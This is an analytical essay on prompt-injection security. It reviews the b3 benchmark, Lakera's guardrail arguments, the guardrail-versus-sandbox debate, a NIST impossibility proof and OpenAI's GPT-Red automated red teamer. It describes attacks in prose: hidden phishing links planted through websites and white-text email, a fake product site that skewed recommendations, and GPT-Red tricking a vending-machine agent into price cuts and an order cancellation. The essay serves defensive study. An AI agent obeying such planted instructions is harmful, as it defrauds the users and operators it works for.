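*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) shifts the focus from passwords to agents. It examines how much an agent's security depends on its backbone, the LLM that makes its decisions. Rojas-Carulla is a co-author, but Haber and Kraft are not. Two of the other authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

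An agent alternates between calling the LLM and running ordinary software that carries out the LLM's output. The LLM keeps no memory between calls, so the text it receives each time must contain all the task information it needs. Researchers can therefore freeze an agent just before a call, insert an attack into that text and score the response, without building the rest of the agent. Bazinska and colleagues call this a threat snapshot. In one snapshot, a travel-planning agent has read several websites and is about to write an itinerary for Armenia. The attacker controls one of the sites and succeeds if a phishing link appears in the itinerary.

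The benchmark, called b3, has ten such agents, each with three levels of protection: a basic system prompt, a stronger one, and the basic one plus a check by the same LLM. The researchers recruited 947 people to attack the agents through a new Gandalf game. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. After trying the successful ones on seven models, the researchers kept the 210 strongest. They tested 34 models, some with reasoning both on and off, and scored 3,150 responses for each model at each reasoning setting. A model's vulnerability score is the average of its response scores, from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

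A snapshot covers one step, but many attacks on agents need several. For example, a malicious website might have to fool a research agent, whose report must then fool a trading agent into buying a stock. Bazinska and colleagues suggest scoring each step and taking the lowest score as a lower bound on the total risk. This is wrong for any particular chain of steps. If two independent steps succeed 50 and 40 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 20 percent of the time, which is less than the proposed lower bound of 40 percent. Other routes to the same harm could raise the total risk, so the lowest score isn't a reliable upper bound either.

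### Which models held up

Models were generally more secure when they reasoned before answering, except for two very small ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. Bazinska and colleagues note that this overall result contradicts the results of an earlier public competition reported by Zou and colleagues in 2025. Reasoning may matter because, as *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found, reasoning agents decide whether to follow an injected instruction while they reason, not when they first read it. Reasoning can therefore lead a model to recognize the attack or to justify following the instruction.

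Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones from the same family. Closed models, which people can use only through a provider's service, did better than models anyone can download. But a provider's service may include extra filters, so this comparison is partly between a finished product and a model on its own.

More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable in the comparison, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Later studies found a weaker link between capability and security. In a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable.

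In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as complete agents working at a command line. The correlation between models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and attackers' success was −0.28, so the scores account for only about 8 percent of the variation in attackers' success. A company takes a considerable risk if it buys the most capable model on the assumption that it is also the safest.

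The b3 ranking also depends on a fixed set of attacks, a practice Pfister and colleagues had criticized in other tests. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences and found that they worked again on the same model in 67.2 percent of trials, but on other models in only 11.8 percent. A model could therefore score well on b3 partly because the attacks were developed against other models. Bazinska and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing attacks that worked well across seven models. Their ranking stayed the same when they excluded each model's results on attacks that players had originally developed against it.

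Another of their checks is weak evidence that the ten agents represent agents in general. They built ten new snapshots and had an LLM adapt the attacks to them. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. When they adapted the attacks back to the original snapshots, the correlation was 0.57. They report that about 97 and 90 percent of random rankings, respectively, would score lower. Those percentages fit a comparison of about seven models, because with 34 a correlation of 0.57 would almost never arise by chance.

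Anyone can run b3 through Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, but the public attacks are much weaker than the 210 that Bazinska and colleagues withheld. The public attacks score 0.18 on average, and the withheld ones score 0.56. The team withheld them to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training models to pass the test. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can't fully reproduce the published ranking.

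The benchmark also doesn't measure usefulness, as its authors acknowledge, so a developer choosing a model still needs to weigh security against usefulness, as described in *Gandalf the Red*.

The choice of backbone may matter less for security when protection outside the model is strong enough. *SecureGARD* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's behavior against explicit rules, and no attack succeeded with any of the five backbones tested. The backbone still greatly affected usefulness, as the agents completed between 23.4 and 61.4 percent of tasks when not under attack. However, all five backbones faced the same set of attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers have broken defenses previously reported to stop every attack. Bazinska and colleagues hope to replace their crowd of players with automated attackers that keep adapting, an idea Rojas-Carulla takes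 much further in his essays.

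## Rojas-Carulla's case that only AI can secure AI

Between March and June 2025, Rojas-Carulla published three essays on Lakera's website arguing that AI systems need a new kind of security with AI at its core. The essays are short, combative and partly advertising, but they also contain the argument missing from Kraft's remark about an "AI-first problem".

### Data that acts as code

In *Day Zero*, Rojas-Carulla (2025) starts from two attacks. In the first, researchers built a website about a camera that didn't exist and hid instructions to LLMs in its pages. When they asked Bing's search assistant to choose the best of several cameras, it often recommended the fake one, even over prominent real ones. In the second, Lakera's team attacked the Gemini assistant in Google's office software by sending an email with instructions in white text, which a person wouldn't see. When the user asked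 for a summary, the assistant read the hidden text and added a phishing link.

Both are indirect prompt injections. Rojas-Carulla argues that data can act as an executable program because an LLM doesn't strictly separate instructions from data. He doesn't claim that older problems have gone away. A badly configured database still leaks data, whether or not it's connected to an LLM.

LLMs are useful because they can act on almost any input, including foreign languages and computer code, and attackers exploit the same flexibility. Rojas-Carulla argues that developers therefore struggle to patch the flaw without making the model worse at its job, and that retraining often takes a lot of computing power. He concludes that AI is the only available way to spot attacks in data and to produce good attacks for testing.

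A list of forbidden phrases fails because of this flexibility, but developers could still limit what happens after an attacker fools the model. A rule that strips links from email summaries would have foiled the Gemini attack without detecting it, though users would have lost legitimate links too.

The camera example is harder for everyone. The harm is the recommendation itself, so removing a permission would not prevent it. A guardrail might detect the hidden instructions, but it would have nothing to detect if a seller published false praise with no instructions in it.

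### The lesson from image recognition

In *The Security Company of the Future Will Look Like OpenAI*, published in May, Rojas-Carulla (2025) reports that 11-year-olds have written prompts that got past all of Gandalf's defenses. He concludes that the barrier to entry for attackers has dropped to zero, and that they now need imagination more than technical skill.

The children show that an attacker doesn't need to know how to program. But attacks do require some skill, since very few players beat the last level of Lakera's randomized game.

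In the same essay, Rojas-Carulla distinguishes using AI for security from securing AI. A vendor that adds a chatbot to help analysts sort through alarms has improved its old product, but it hasn't protected the customer's AI agent from a malicious email. He compares this to putting satellite navigation in a car and calling the car autonomous. The distinction matters to buyers because vendors can sell both kinds of product as "AI security", but it doesn't settle whether only AI can protect the agent.

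In *What the AI Past Teaches Us About the Future of AI Security*, Rojas-Carulla (2025) argues from history that only AI can secure AI. Programmers once tried to recognize cats with hand-written rules about ears and tails. The rules failed when a cat was in the dark or in a Halloween costume, so the programmers wrote exceptions, and then exceptions to those. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learned from labeled images, easily won a leading image-recognition contest. Learned systems soon took over image recognition, and later language. Rojas-Carulla thinks that most AI security is still at the stage before AlexNet, because companies block one phrasing and attackers find ten more. He grants that static tools cover the basics, but he wants models that learn to recognize attacks they have never seen.

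This is a good argument against word filters, but it has a gap as an argument for learned guardrails. AlexNet had to be right about most of the photographs it was likely to be given, and those weren't chosen to fool it. Attackers look for inputs that a guardrail gets wrong, and when one attempt fails they try another.

The essay leaves out a later part of this history. By the end of 2013, researchers had shown that they could make AlexNet and similar networks misread a photograph by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Learned networks had beaten hand-written rules at recognizing ordinary pictures, but they were still easy to deceive on purpose, and security systems must withstand deliberate deception.

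Rojas-Carulla partly concedes this in "Day Zero", where he compares the task to building a self-driving car that must also withstand people trying to make it fail. In the June essay he mentions attackers who reword a blocked prompt, but he treats the rewording as more variety for a model to learn.

Spam filtering would have been a better precedent. Spammers adapt to filters, the filters are updated with new spam, and most inboxes stay usable. But a missed prompt injection could trigger a payment, which is more harmful than the few seconds wasted on a missed spam message.

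### The dispute over guardrails

Sander Schulhoff, who organized HackAPrompt, an early public prompt-injection competition, thinks guardrails add little against determined attackers. Such attackers keep trying until they find a prompt that works.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, would rather assume that some attacks will succeed. He prefers sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can do little damage, and tight limits on what the agent can reach. He is especially wary of agents that combine access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out. If the agent can't send information out, an attacker who fools the model still can't collect the data. In "Day Zero", Rojas-Carulla recommends Willison's blog to readers who want to know more about prompt attacks.

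Willison's position is the more serious challenge to the essays because the AlexNet story doesn't apply to it. The rules that failed in image recognition were written to recognize objects, whereas a rule that an agent may not send email doesn't have to recognize anything, so it works equally well against an attack nobody has thought of yet.

Researchers who adapt their attacks to a particular defense have repeatedly broken most of the defenses they tested, including learned ones that had done very well against fixed attacks. That is a reason not to rely on any guardrail alone, whether its rules are hand-written or learned.

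### NIST's proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, set out the proof in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his article in May 2026. He defines guardrails broadly enough to include learned safety classifiers, so the result would apply to Lakera's products as much as to a list of banned words.

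The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It goes roughly like this:

1. Call a prompt complex if every program that prints it is longer than n bits.
2. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can pad a forbidden prompt with harmless words. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so some forbidden prompts are complex.
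3. Suppose a checker could verify, for some forbidden prompt, that it is complex. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt that the checker certifies.
4. That program is short. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. A short program would then have printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never certify such a prompt as complex.

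The steps show that a checker can't prove certain true statements about the complexity of forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. A guardrail can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the length of the shortest program that would print the request. He also defines the forbidden prompts as the ones the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the proof is about prompts the policy already stops. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample to his conclusion, because it is finite and no attack gets past it.

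Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete table of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail. He is right that nobody has the resources to check every possible prompt, but that is a practical obstacle unrelated to Gödel's work.

NIST's conclusion is probably true of any guardrail that still lets people do useful work. The long record of broken defenses is the reason to believe it, and the theorem adds little.

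NIST's advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. The agency wants red teams to search constantly for new attacks, developers to keep updating guardrails in response, and organizations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. The first two measures are close to what Lakera sells, and the third is close to Willison's view.

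### What guardrails can still add

A guardrail vendor can accept most of this criticism and reply that a guardrail needn't be perfect if it adapts and is one layer among several. Check Point (2025) claimed detection rates above 98 percent when it announced the purchase of Lakera. Even at 98 percent, an attacker with 50 independent tries has a 64 percent chance of success. If the application closes the account after three blocked messages, the chance falls to about 6 percent. A blocked message also alerts the operator to an attack, which a sandbox may not do. The founders also found in their experiments that different defenses miss different attacks.

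This reply works best when the attacker types into the application. An attacker who plants instructions on a website has no account to close and may be able to buy the same guardrail and practice against it in private.

False alarms limit how strict the guardrail can be. Check Point puts Lakera's false positive rate below 0.5 percent. If an assistant reads 10,000 emails and one contains an attack, a guardrail with a 0.5 percent rate would probably catch the attack but would also flag about 50 harmless emails. Staff who have to check 50 false alarms for each real attack will soon stop looking carefully.

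Although their supporters disagree, a company can combine the two approaches by first removing every permission its agent doesn't need, and then putting guardrails around the rest. This order gives Willison's advice priority, and guardrails are then worth having mainly where an agent must both read text from strangers and take actions.

Both sides have a financial interest. Lakera sold guardrails, and the "legacy" vendors Rojas-Carulla warned readers against were its competitors. Schulhoff's businesses, which run red-teaming competitions and sell training, benefit if customers believe that products alone won't protect them. Willison sells no security product.

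### A red teamer better than people

Rojas-Carulla also wanted to use AI for attack. In "Day Zero" he called human crowds the gold standard for red teaming, citing Gandalf, but said that cost, speed and scale limit them. His goal was an automated red teamer better than any human expert, and he promised a public benchmark to measure such systems. When Bazinska and colleagues built b3 later that year, they still collected their attacks from people.

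OpenAI announced a system of this kind on July 15, 2026. The company used self-play to train GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it made a defending model fail, for example by following a planted instruction. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email, a banner on a webpage or the output of a tool.

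OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, using a copy of the test environments from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, while the human red-teamers did so in 13 percent. The comparison favors GPT-Red because it counts scenarios broken, which rewards an attacker that never gets tired, and because GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models. The gap is still large enough to say that Rojas-Carulla was right about where red teaming was going, and the shift took only 16 months.

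GPT-Red also beat a live system, an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation and then used its attack on the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals:

- cutting the price of an expensive item to the permitted minimum of $0.50
- getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50
- canceling another customer's order

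OpenAI presents this as evidence of GPT-Red's strength, but it is also good evidence for Willison's position. A minimum price based on each item's cost would have prevented both 50-cent offers, however persuasive the attack. A check on who had placed the order would have prevented the cancellation. Ordinary programmers could write both rules without machine learning.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. This attack worked over 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. It also found no loss of general ability, whereas "Day Zero" claims that patching LLMs makes them perform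 worse.

So the trade-off was less severe than Rojas-Carulla thought, at least for a company that can afford the training. He was right about the computing power, since OpenAI used as much to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after it has learned from raw text. The 0.05 percent was measured against the attacker that GPT-5.6 had trained with, and a different attacker might do better. OpenAI still uses human red-teamers, layered safeguards and live monitoring.

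Rojas-Carulla had predicted that the security company of the future would look like OpenAI. GPT-Red came from OpenAI itself, which is further evidence against Haber's doubt that model providers would fix such problems. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so other companies that want to test their own agents still have to find a red teamer elsewhere.

### The sale to Check Point

"You don't stop a transformer with a firewall," Rojas-Carulla wrote on May 20, 2025. A transformer is the type of neural network behind LLMs, and a firewall filters network traffic. On September 16, 2025, Check Point, which has made firewalls since the 1990s, announced that it would buy Lakera.

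Check Point didn't disclose the price at the time. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* estimated it at $300 million and put Lakera's staff at about 70. In its annual results, Check Point (2026) reported completing the purchase in the fourth quarter of 2025 for approximately $190 million in net cash. Net cash usually excludes the money already in the acquired company's accounts, and it may exclude shares or later payments to staff, so the two figures could describe the same deal, though the lower one is better documented.

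Haber said Lakera was joining Check Point to "accelerate and scale our mission globally". Founders say similar things in most acquisition announcements, and it reveals little beyond a wish for more customers. Rojas-Carulla and Kraft don't appear to have given their reasons publicly.

Check Point considered more than 20 startups, according to CTech, and praised Lakera's "AI-first DNA" in its post on the deal. The press release describes data as "the new executable", the central idea of "Day Zero".

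The sale is consistent with the technical claim in the May essay. Rojas-Carulla meant that tools designed for conventional software can't recognize an attack written in ordinary language, and Check Point apparently bought a learned detector because it agreed. It has since added Lakera's technology to CloudGuard WAF, a web application firewall that already used machine learning and is now also meant to protect transformers. In its post about the product, Check Point says traditional security was never designed for this kind of interaction.

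The sale does count against his business forecast. He expected the winners to be new companies that built their defenses from the ground up, and his model was CrowdStrike, which he credits with rethinking how to protect computers in the cloud era. Lakera instead became part of an established vendor, as did several of its rivals. Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Tenable bought Apex. CrowdStrike itself announced it would buy Pangea, another AI security firm, on the same day as the Lakera deal, according to SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera*.
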